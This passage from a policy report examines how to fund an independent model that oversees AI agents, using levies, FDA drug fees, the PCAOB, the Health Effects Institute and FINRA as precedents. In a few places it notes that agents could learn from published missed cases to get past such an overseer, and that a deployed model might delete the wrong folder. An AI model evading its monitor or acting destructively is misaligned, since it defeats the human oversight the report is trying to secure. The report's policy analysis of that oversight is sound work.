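rate = $1 billion / total value of whatever the levy is charged on

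The table shows how much three hypothetical companies that train frontier models would pay. All figures are invented. The first company sells only AI, has revenue of $45 billion a year and spends $25 billion a year on computing for training and research. The second is a technology conglomerate with annual revenue of $450 billion, including $50 billion from AI, and it spends $20 billion a year on computing for the same purposes. The third is a newer AI company whose annual revenue and annual spending on this computing are both $5 billion. Only the conglomerate builds its own data centres, at a cost of $200 billion a year, and the other two rent.

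| What the levy is charged on | Rate | AI company | Conglomerate | Newer company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All revenue | 0.2% | $90 million | $900 million | $10 million |
| Revenue from AI | 1% | $450 million | $500 million | $50 million |
| Training and research computing | 2% | $500 million | $400 million | $100 million |
| Data-centre investment | 0.5% | $0 | $1 billion | $0 |
| Nothing (equal shares) | n/a | $333 million | $333 million | $333 million |

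Under equal shares, the newer company would pay 6.7% of its revenue and the conglomerate less than 0.1%. For an office that costs $12 million, each company would pay $4 million, which even the newer company could easily afford. New York can leave "pro rata" undefined while the charge is small, but it couldn't if the charge had to fund a frontier-scale model.

Actual spending on computing gives a similar rate to the one in the table. Raising $1 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic alone would take 1.1% of their combined computing budgets of about $90 billion a year. If 40% of that computing serves customers and the levy exempts it, the rate rises to 1.9%.

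The rate would be lowest if the charge were based on spending on data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest at most about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune, so a rate of about 0.14% would raise $1 billion. Amazon would pay $297 million, Alphabet $277 million, Microsoft $230 million and Meta $196 million. The true rate would be somewhat higher, because the $740 billion covers all their capital spending, including things like Amazon's warehouses.

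Income from a fixed-rate levy grows with the industry, which gives it an advantage over a grant. If spending on computing doubled each year, as the cost of the largest training runs does, a levy on that spending could keep paying for new overseers without a rate increase. New York's present formula could keep up only if legislators agreed to double the budget every year.

### How companies could avoid each charge

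A company can relabel its AI revenue easily, even though it would struggle to hide revenue altogether. If it sells an office suite with an AI assistant, it has to decide how much of the price is for the assistant, and under a levy on AI revenue it would choose a low number. A levy on all revenue avoids this problem, but a conglomerate would then pay most of the total because of its advertising or shopping business, which has little to do with the risk. A company that gives its model away would pay almost nothing under a levy on AI revenue, even if many people use the model.

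A charge based on profit would be even easier to avoid. The European Union charges very large online platforms for their supervision under its Digital Services Act, but caps the fee at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. A similar cap on an AI levy might exempt developers that most need oversight, such as Anthropic if its recent losses continued. Even at the full 0.05%, the levy would raise $1 billion only if developers made $2 trillion in profit.

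The computing used for training is the closest measure of how much a developer adds to the risk from new models, but it is difficult to define because a model's attempts during reinforcement learning look a lot like work for customers. An auditor would need detailed records to tell the two apart. Developers could also avoid the levy by training abroad, unless it counted their computing worldwide.

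A company could also train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation, which needs much less computing. The earlier New York draft defined distillation, but the amended act does not. A developer that distilled its own model would still pay for the large one, but a company that distilled another developer's model might stay below 10^26 operations and pay nothing, even if its copy was nearly as capable.

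A levy on computing would make developers pay extra to train their own oversight-only models, unless the law exempted those models. An exemption would encourage developers to describe ordinary training runs as oversight, so an auditor would have to check such claims.

Data centres are the hardest to hide, since they are enormous and public companies publish their capital spending. But developers that rent computing would bear a charge on data centres only through higher prices, which hospitals and universities renting from the same data centres would also pay. Companies could also build elsewhere. In July 2026, Hochul ordered a year-long halt to the construction of large data centres in New York, so a levy on new ones in the state would have raised little.

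### Free riding and political control

The best argument for a levy is that it solves the free-riding problem. The three developers that each gained by refusing to pay for a shared overseer would all be better off if a law made them all pay. No developer would have to worry that a competitor covered by the law will spend the money on a better product instead.

The developers who create the risk also pay to reduce it. A levy that rises with the amount of computing they use gives them a reason to train fewer large models, but at 1% or 2% this incentive would be slight, and less useful than the money raised.

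The third advantage is that no developer can cut the overseer's income after an unwelcome finding, because it has to pay the levy unless it leaves the market. This matters a lot when only a few companies pay, since an auditor with five clients has to worry that one of them will leave.

A compulsory charge replaces dependence on developers with dependence on legislators, who may set too small a budget and whom developers can lobby to cut it. Harris described the Department of Financial Services as underfunded and understaffed when she took over, even though the companies it regulated could have been charged more. Fee-funded regulators in other industries have faced the same problem.

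### Costs to customers and smaller companies

Developers would probably pass much of the charge on to their customers. If they passed on all of a 1% levy on AI revenue, a $20 subscription would cost $20.20. Businesses that use agents benefit from having them checked, so it seems reasonable for these businesses to pay part of the cost. Passing on the charge is harder to justify if the levy applies to all revenue, because it could raise prices for people who buy advertising or groceries from a conglomerate but never use an agent.

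Critics could also argue that a levy protects large companies by burdening new ones. This is true if every company pays an equal share, but much less so if the charge rises with revenue. New York also exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less. Under a 1% levy with that exemption, a company with revenue of $501 million would owe about $5 million, while one with $499 million would owe nothing. Charging only the revenue above $500 million would remove this jump.

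Under the exemption, a small company with a powerful model would create risk without paying the charge. If the overseer didn't cover its agents either, the public would have no protection from them. It would be better to exempt small companies from the charge but still require them to use the overseer.

A developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would still owe the charge if it kept offering its model in New York. To avoid the charge, it would have to give up its New York customers, which it is unlikely to do to save a share of a $12 million budget.

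The US Constitution might make a $1 billion levy different. Under the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady*, a state tax on business that crosses state lines must be fairly apportioned, so New York could not tax all of a company's worldwide revenue. If it could charge only the 8% of the three companies' AI revenue that came from New York, it would have to raise the $1 billion from $8 billion of revenue instead of $100 billion, and the rate would rise from 1% to 12.5%. A developer that earned a profit of less than 12.5% on its sales in the state would do better to leave, unless it could raise its prices. This is a serious obstacle to any one state paying for a frontier-scale overseer.

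### Federal pre-emption

Even New York's small charge may not survive, because the federal government wants a national policy to replace state AI laws, which is called pre-emption. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state laws in court. Government Technology's *New York's New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards* reports that states that resist could also lose federal broadband money. A later White House policy framework called for pre-empting state laws that regulate AI development, and DWT considers the New York and California laws possible prime targets.

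A White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation, and that "the most restrictive States" should not decide national policy. It would be wasteful for several states to charge for the same work. Illinois has its own AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch. If Illinois, California and New York each trained a frontier-scale overseer, developers would pay three times for much the same protection. The states could avoid this by sharing one overseer and dividing its cost.

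An executive order cannot repeal a state law such as the RAISE Act, so the charge stands unless Congress overrides the act or a court strikes it down. Even if neither happens, the threat of losing the charge could make it hard to plan a large model. An office of 40 people could survive a few months without income while a court considered the case, but a training run on rented chips might have to stop, and the team could lose its place in the queue for computing.

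Pre-emption is a much weaker objection to a levy imposed by Congress. A national levy could charge developers' business in every state, which would keep the rate near 1% of AI revenue in the invented example. It would also leave companies with fewer places to move to avoid it. Congress could offer the industry a single federal charge that replaces the state ones.

Federal legislators have so far shown more interest in requiring controls on AI systems than in charging developers. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced a bill that would require developers to maintain, at their own expense, the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their AI systems. The bill would not create an overseer, but a publicly funded overseer with authority to use those controls could stop an agent directly, which New York's office cannot do.

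## Compulsory and shared funding in medicine, auditing and air pollution

New York has not yet collected its charge, so nobody can tell whether its AI office will be lenient towards the companies that pay for it. Other American overseers have relied on industry money for decades. Vehicle makers have shared the cost of air pollution research with the government since 1980, drug companies have paid towards the review of their own products since 1992, and listed companies have paid for a regulator of their auditors since 2003. All three have produced findings that some of their funders disliked.

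### Drug application fees

In the 1980s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to review a new drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began to pay fees so that the agency could hire more reviewers, and the agency promised to meet deadlines in return. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* lists two fees, one for each application and another for certain approved products. A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug.

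RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* gives the fee for an application with clinical data as $4,600,753, and the programme's base revenue as $1.515 billion before inflation and other adjustments. A single application brings in about 0.3% of the total, whereas an AI assessor with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each. Drug companies also can't pressure the FDA by threatening to leave, because no other body can approve a drug for the US market.

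The FDA says industry fees covered about two-thirds of its human drug programme in the early 2020s, and taxes paid for the rest. It can collect the fees only if Congress keeps tax funding above a minimum, which stops legislators from replacing taxes with fees altogether.

The companies' influence comes from the renewal of the law. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, Congress must reauthorise the fees every five years, and the present authority ends in September 2027. The FDA and the industry negotiate the fees and a set of "performance goals", mostly about speed, before Congress makes the final decision (Holland & Knight, 2026). Because the FDA relies on the fees to pay its reviewers, it has to agree terms with the companies it regulates before that income runs out.

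People outside the industry have much less say. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 sessions with industry between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026, and three with patients' groups and other outsiders by 9 January. At another meeting with outsiders in April, several participants criticised the exclusion of independent researchers from the industry sessions. Participants also complained that the agreement had no measure of whether the fees were producing faster, safer drugs (FDA, 2026).

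Industry also seems to have won a concession on the fees themselves. The FDA had wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that run a drug's first human trials overseas. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that negotiators replaced the penalty with a discount of about $2 million for testing in the United States. The proposal the FDA published in August halves the application fee for companies that run at least one early trial in the United States, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

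### Faster reviews and later safety problems

In a 2002 report, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that reviews had become faster, with the median approval time for standard new drugs falling from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that safety problems later led companies to withdraw 3.10% of the drugs approved between 1985 and 1992, and 3.47% of those approved between 1993 and 2000. So few drugs were withdrawn that the difference could easily be due to chance.

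Frank and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2014) tracked withdrawals and new black-box warnings, the FDA's most serious label warnings, for 748 new drugs approved between 1975 and 2009. Within 16 years of approval, the combined rate was 26.7 per 100 drugs approved after the 1992 act and 21.2 per 100 approved before it. This fits the worry that the fees made reviews less careful, but the FDA may also have become better at noticing harm or readier to warn about it.

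In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals bunched in the weeks before each review deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, and 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, compared with drugs approved at other times. Because there were so few withdrawals, the range of uncertainty for the withdrawal figure was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the data, though Carpenter and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2012.

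Companies paid fees for the drugs in both groups, so this comparison suggests that the deadlines caused any harm, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the fees. Reviewers at an agency funded entirely by taxes might also rush to meet a deadline. But the FDA accepted the deadlines in exchange for the fees.

Faster review also helps patients waiting for a good drug. In a 2005 working paper, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access under the act saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew caused the loss of at most 56,000. The second figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but the gap is large enough that the act may well have been worth somewhat less careful review.

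Developers that negotiated the fees for an AI overseer would probably also ask for speed. They might want it to decide 99% of cases within half a second, or to block fewer than 1% of tasks. The overseer's makers could meet the second goal simply by loosening its threshold for blocking. A law that set such goals would also need a goal for missed harms, which testers could measure by giving the overseer dangerous actions whose results they already knew.

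The proposed drug agreement would slightly ease deadline pressure. If inspectors find faults in a factory, the FDA could extend its deadline once, by three months, while the company responds. An overseer that refers doubtful actions to a person would also need to be able to extend its deadline.

### Listed companies pay for the audit regulator

Auditors check a company's accounts, but the company pays them. After accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. The board is a non-profit corporation that inspects audit firms, sets standards for them and punishes violations. Most of its money comes from the companies these firms audit, and the firms pay much smaller registration and annual fees.

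The law fixes how to divide the bill. Under the text in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021), a listed company's share is:

company's charge = total due from companies × (company's average market value / combined average market value of all paying companies)

Companies owe a total of $280.3 million for 2026, so one with 1% of the combined market value would pay about $2.8 million. Brokers and dealers pay another $25.7 million. According to PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, most companies worth $75 million or less are exempt, and refusing to pay breaks the law. When the board sent its first bills, almost two-thirds of the companies owed $1,000 or less, and the 1,000 largest paid 87% of the total, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*.

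Shareholders benefit from reliable accounts, so the payers have some interest in strict inspections. A company's managers may not share that interest, but they can't withhold the money or choose another regulator. The statute also directs fines to scholarships for accounting students, so the board gains no money by finding fault. The board may earn other income only if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees it, judges that the income would not jeopardise the board's independence.

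Evidence suggests that the inspections improved audits. Some foreign governments did not let the board inspect audit firms in their countries, so in 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. The two groups worked in different countries, so other differences may explain part of the result.

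The equivalent for AI would be to charge the businesses that buy agents instead of the developers. A 1% charge on $100 billion of purchases would raise $1 billion from many thousands of businesses. The overseer would not be judging its funders' models, and no single funder would be large enough to bargain with it. Customers might bear much of the cost even if developers were charged. Developers could still lobby on behalf of customers who dislike having tasks blocked.

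### Political control of a protected income

The formula protects the board from the audit firms but not from politicians, because the SEC approves the board's budget and appoints its members. In 2010, the Supreme Court gave the SEC the power to dismiss members without a particular reason. Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul* (2025) counts three overhauls of the board's membership in less than ten years, under SEC chairs appointed by both parties. In the latest, SEC chair Paul Atkins pushed out the board's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025.

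Congress came close to abolishing the board that summer. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have moved its work into the SEC and ended the fee. The SEC had set aside up to $100 million for that work, a quarter of what the board was spending. Flook (2025) reports in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate* that the plan stalled on 19 June, when the Senate's adviser on procedure ruled that it needed 60 votes under a rule about budget bills. Nothing in the funding formula could have protected the board's income from the bill.

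The board's budget then fell from $399.7 million for 2025 to $362.1 million for 2026. It planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817, and its chair's pay fell by 52% (Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). In November 2026 it adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC still has to approve (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That is about 12% less than the 2025 budget. Atkins has said that the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026).

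The cuts alone don't prove that oversight became weaker. An outgoing board member told her colleagues that the budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, and that the board had underspent its budget by an average of more than 7% a year since 2018. An overseer that doesn't need the payers' permission can waste their money, so there is a fair reason for somebody else to approve its budget.

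The White House budget office decided that automatic federal spending cuts apply to the board, even though its fees are by statute not public money and Congress does not have to approve the spending. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) shows that the board had to hold back $22.8 million in 2025 and $20.6 million in 2026. It can spend the withheld money a year later, so the main effect is delay.

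In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the audit firm Ernst & Young, to chair the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) (Ho 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). By August, the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). That month it also published its latest inspection reports on the largest audit firms.

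Those reports were surprisingly good. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the board found that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. The figures come from *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer.

| Year of inspection | Four largest firms | Ernst & Young |
|---|---|---|
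| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

Kramer estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the four firms' improvement from 2024 to 2025 was random. He suspects that the board removed findings its staff had proposed, or that the SEC overturned them. The board dated two of the four reports in May, one in June and Ernst & Young's in late July, though all four had the same date a year earlier. A firm's appeal against its draft findings could explain the different dates.

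But Kramer calls his explanation speculative. The auditors may really have improved, or the inspectors may have picked easier audits. The law keeps the inspection process secret, so outsiders can't compare the drafts with the published reports. If Kramer is right, the audit firms got a lenient regulator through the officials who control its membership and budget, even though the firms supplied little of its income.

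Even if a levy guaranteed an AI overseer's income, the people who appoint its directors could weaken it in the same way, by telling the directors to raise the threshold for blocking an action. Fixed terms for the directors would help, though the 2010 ruling shows that US courts may not uphold them. A rule that the overseer must publish every change to its threshold would be harder to get around quietly.

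### Joint funding at the Health Effects Institute

When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980, neither trusted research the other had paid for. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes "balanced funding" from the agency and the worldwide motor vehicle industry. No law compels the companies to pay. The institute's board is independent of both funders. One committee chooses the studies and researchers, and a second committee, which has no part in that choice, examines the final reports and publishes its comments alongside them.

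The institute is much smaller than the PCAOB. Each side usually gives it around $5 million a year. HigherGov lists an EPA grant towards the institute's plan for 2025 to 2030. The EPA's half of the income depends on politics. In July 2025 the agency announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, one of the two main EPA offices that sponsor the institute.

The best-known test of the institute's independence began with Harvard's Six Cities study. Dockery and colleagues (1993) followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. The EPA relied on the study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups that faced large costs demanded the data, but Harvard had promised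 the participants confidentiality.

Harvard agreed to let the institute choose outsiders to examine the records. A team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa, checked a sample of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the calculation. It found a programming error that had dropped about 1% of the follow-up time. Correcting the error raised the figure from 26% to 28%. The team then tried many other statistical models and still found the link between particles and deaths in most of them.

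The institute published the results in 2000, although they supported rules that would cost some of its funders money. This is good evidence of independence, but the test was easier than it looks. The EPA paid half the bill and had strong reasons to welcome the result, which made it easier for the institute to disappoint its other funders. Power stations also had more to lose from the new limits than vehicle makers did.

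Two years later, researchers on another institute-funded study, covering 90 American cities, discovered that a setting in their software had exaggerated the effect of pollution on daily deaths. The estimated rise in deaths for each extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air fell from 0.41% to 0.27%, a setback for supporters of stricter rules. The institute published the corrected analyses in 2003.

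Neither case involved a finding that both funders disliked. A government and a group of developers that jointly funded an AI overseer might agree more often than the EPA and the car industry do. If both wanted agents to be widely used soon, neither would welcome evidence that the agents were unsafe. Adding a third funder with a different interest, such as insurers, would make the arrangement more robust.

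### Changing who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat can show what would have happened under a different payer, which the experience of three institutions cannot. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. The state required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles from their chimneys, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did.

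The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

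The effect was large, but the researchers changed several things at once, and the repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the new payer. Copying the whole package of random assignment, a fixed fee and a second check would therefore be sensible for AI. As introduced, SB 813, the California bill under which developers would hire their own assessors, has none of the three.

Medical research shows a similar pattern. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed comparisons of drug and device studies and found that those sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Companies may sponsor the products most likely to work, which would explain some of the difference without any bias. The gap is far smaller than in Gujarat, perhaps because other scientists and regulators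 check many drug trials.

### Paying for a model instead of inspectors

The table compares each arrangement's latest annual sum with the estimated costs of the three kinds of overseer.

| Arrangement | Annual sum | Who controls the budget | What the sum could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug application fees | $1.5 billion | The FDA and industry negotiate, and Congress decides | The cheapest overseer trained from scratch ($0.8 billion), and most of the cost of checking 10% of one large developer's output |
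| PCAOB | $350 million | The SEC | An adapted open-weight model ($47 million to $370 million) |
| Health Effects Institute | About $10 million | Its own board | A small specialised monitor ($6 million to $27 million) |

An industry can therefore pay for a frontier-scale model through compulsory fees, at least for one year, but training costs are growing faster than the fees. The base revenue from drug fees rose by almost 6% between 2026 and 2027, while the cost of the largest training runs has roughly doubled each year. If both trends continued for three more years, the fees would reach $1.8 billion and the cheapest frontier-scale overseer would cost $6.4 billion. Fees that rose only with inflation would fall behind almost at once, unlike a levy on developers' computing.

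The procedures are also slow. The PCAOB began discussing its 2026 budget with the SEC in March 2025 and got approval the following January. In those ten months, the price of a frontier run would have risen by almost 80%. Over a five-year agreement like the one for drug fees, the price would rise 32-fold.

A funding delay does more damage to a training run than to a team of inspectors. The 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 delayed the PCAOB's budget by about a month, but its staff kept working. Suppose an overseer's makers had rented enough B300 chips to complete a $155 million run in 90 days, then had to wait 43 days for permission to start. The idle chips would have cost them about $74 million. To avoid this, the law would have to authorize the money for the entire run before anyone reserved the chips.

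AI oversight also has to work faster than drug review or auditing. The FDA usually has ten months to review a standard new drug, and the PCAOB inspects audits that the firms have already finished, but an overseer that blocks an AI agent's actions has to decide within seconds. A committee can't review each decision before the agent acts, so any independent review has to take place before the overseer goes into use, and again on a sample of its past decisions.

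Separate review would still be the easiest feature to copy. One group could train the overseer, and another that had no part in its design could test it and publish the results. Krewski's team repeated the Harvard calculation, but these reviewers could not repeat the training, because that would double the cost. They could instead test the finished model on 10,000 difficult cases. At $100 a case, the rate assumed earlier for training data, the experts' work would cost $1 million.

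Openness is the hardest part to copy. Krewski's team could publish its methods in full and keep only the participants' details private. If reviewers published the cases an overseer missed, they would show criminals, and perhaps the agents themselves, how to get past it. The records also contain customers' confidential work and developers' trade secrets. The reviewers could publish the error rate and give the missed cases only to the overseer's makers, but the public would then have to trust the reviewers, as investors have to trust the PCAOB.

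## A body funded by the companies it oversees

Congress created the PCAOB and wrote into law who must pay for it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI, funded mostly by the industry. Two months later, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning to start one themselves, without a government agency to supervise it. Together, the three could easily afford a frontier-scale overseer, but nothing would require them to keep paying for it or require anyone else to join.

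### From Hassabis's essay to a plan without the government

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called for a US standards body that would test the most capable models before release. Its funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", partly to attract technical staff and pay for computing. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

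The body would spend this money on tests, not on training an oversight-only model. Suppose it tested 20 models a year on 10,000 long tasks each, and each task used $500 of computing. It would spend $100 million a year. That could pay for adapting an open-weight model into an overseer, but training one from scratch would cost at least eight times as much. Testing before release also misses some failures, because a model that passes every test can still delete the wrong folder after it is released.

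The idea quickly won support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers and reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. The White House was already reviewing a version that the SEC would oversee. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

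OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

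*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), published on a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of what the authority would do. The authority would write rules for reporting incidents, accredit outside auditors, support third-party tests and set out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some of the group doubted that it had the resources. The centre's director had resigned in July after about three months in the job.

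The candidates to lead the authority included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, was on the list of possible scientific advisers, though the working group had not yet approached everyone it was considering. METR takes no money from AI companies, so if Barnes took a paid post at a body those companies fund, it would weaken one of METR's main claims to independence.

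None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch, a budget or a chief executive by early December. They still seem to want governments involved. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published three days before the September report, argues that the United States should lead on international standards. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

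### How FINRA works

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join. Members pay more than $1 billion a year in fees, which rise with each firm's revenue, number of brokers and trading volume. Unlike the PCAOB, FINRA keeps the fines it collects, but it sets no target for them in its budget.

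The SEC supervises FINRA closely. It approves new rules, receives a filing for every fee change and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. It can also remove FINRA's officers or restrict its powers. Members from outside the industry must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that this protection can weaken over time as the outside members acquire conflicts of interest.

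Critics have long accused FINRA of going easy on the firms that fund it. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, several whistleblowers, and Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement. Bennett has said that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA gained the power to label firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

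FINRA's public database of brokers' records offers evidence both for and against industry-funded oversight. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used it in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those dismissed found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA was evidently leaving many offenders in the business. But the economists could measure this only because FINRA collects and publishes the records.

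The best evidence for FINRA's defenders is a comparison with investment advisers, whom the SEC inspects itself on a budget that Congress sets. In a 2011 study, the SEC's staff calculated that the average adviser could expect an examination less than once every 11 years. FINRA examined most brokers at least once every four years. The staff suggested charging advisers fees or giving them a self-regulatory organisation of their own. An underfunded public inspector may therefore protect people less than a well-funded private one, even if the private one is somewhat lenient.

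### What the authority would lose without a supervisor

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary testing at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
| Funding | Fees on members | Mostly from industry | No budget published |
| Supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release without passing | Not set out |

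The most important feature of FINRA that the authority would lack is compulsory membership. A brokerage that leaves FINRA has to stop serving the public, but a developer that left the authority could keep selling its models. The authority could sue a member for breaking a contract, though the members would have written the contract. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wants a clear and precise plan for making it mandatory.

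The authority would also have no government power. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA itself probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may exercise government power only under the government's supervision. A court would be even less likely to let an unsupervised authority keep a company's model off the market.

People sometimes cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as an argument for doing without a supervisor. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, fearing that another accident at any plant could close all of them. They fund it, and its inspectors rate their plants. The institute could be severe with these companies. In 1988, its criticism of Philadelphia Electric, whose operators had slept on duty at the Peach Bottom plant, helped force out the company's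 chief executive.

But the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shut Peach Bottom down the year before. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that its influence depended heavily on the commission's backing. AI developers may share the electricity companies' fear, since a disaster caused by one developer could bring restrictions on them all, but they have no equivalent of the commission.

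Supervision also has drawbacks. SEC officials have repeatedly replaced the PCAOB's board, and an administration that dismisses warnings about AI as hoaxes might appoint directors who want a weak overseer. An authority without a supervisor would at least avoid that risk, and it could start sooner, which matters if passing a law would take years.

### Smaller pools of money

Developers have pooled money for safety before, on a much smaller scale. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its AI Safety Fund began with more than $10 million, according to *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The four companies gave only part of that, and the rest came from the Packard Foundation, the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors. Anthropic now spends $10 million on computing in a little over two hours.

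An outside organisation, Meridian Prime, ran the fund and first asked for proposals on ways to evaluate frontier models, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This meant the companies did not choose the research. But even if the whole $10 million had gone to one grant, it would have paid for little more than a small specialised monitor, and the companies had promised nothing further. The fund shows that competitors can share a modest research bill, but it is not evidence that they would share a large one every year.

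A common fund for independent assessments would give developers less control. Each developer would pay into the fund, and someone else would choose who examined its models, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned pollution auditors to factories. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, the fund would receive $100 million a year. Nguyen and colleagues would have developers commit, in a single agreement, to several years of funding and to providing access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw the money or the access.

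Nguyen and colleagues would also limit the industry's money to some of the work, with developers paying for shared testing equipment and only outside funders paying to define what "safe" means. They compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned their fees from the issuers of the securities they rated.

This division would suit an oversight-only model well, because most of the cost is separate from the sensitive decisions. Training the overseer from scratch costs at least $800 million, nearly all of it for computing. Deciding which harms it should look for and where to set its threshold might take 30 people at $300,000 each, or $9 million a year. Developers could pay for the computing and a neutral donor could pay for the staff. The staff's contract would have to let them change the threshold without the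 developers' consent, or the separate funding would achieve little.

### A mutual insurer

In the 2025 paper on regulation by insurance, the insurer proposed for AI developers is a mutual, which means its customers own it. It could pay for an overseer out of its premiums. An invented example with three developers shows why each might agree to this.

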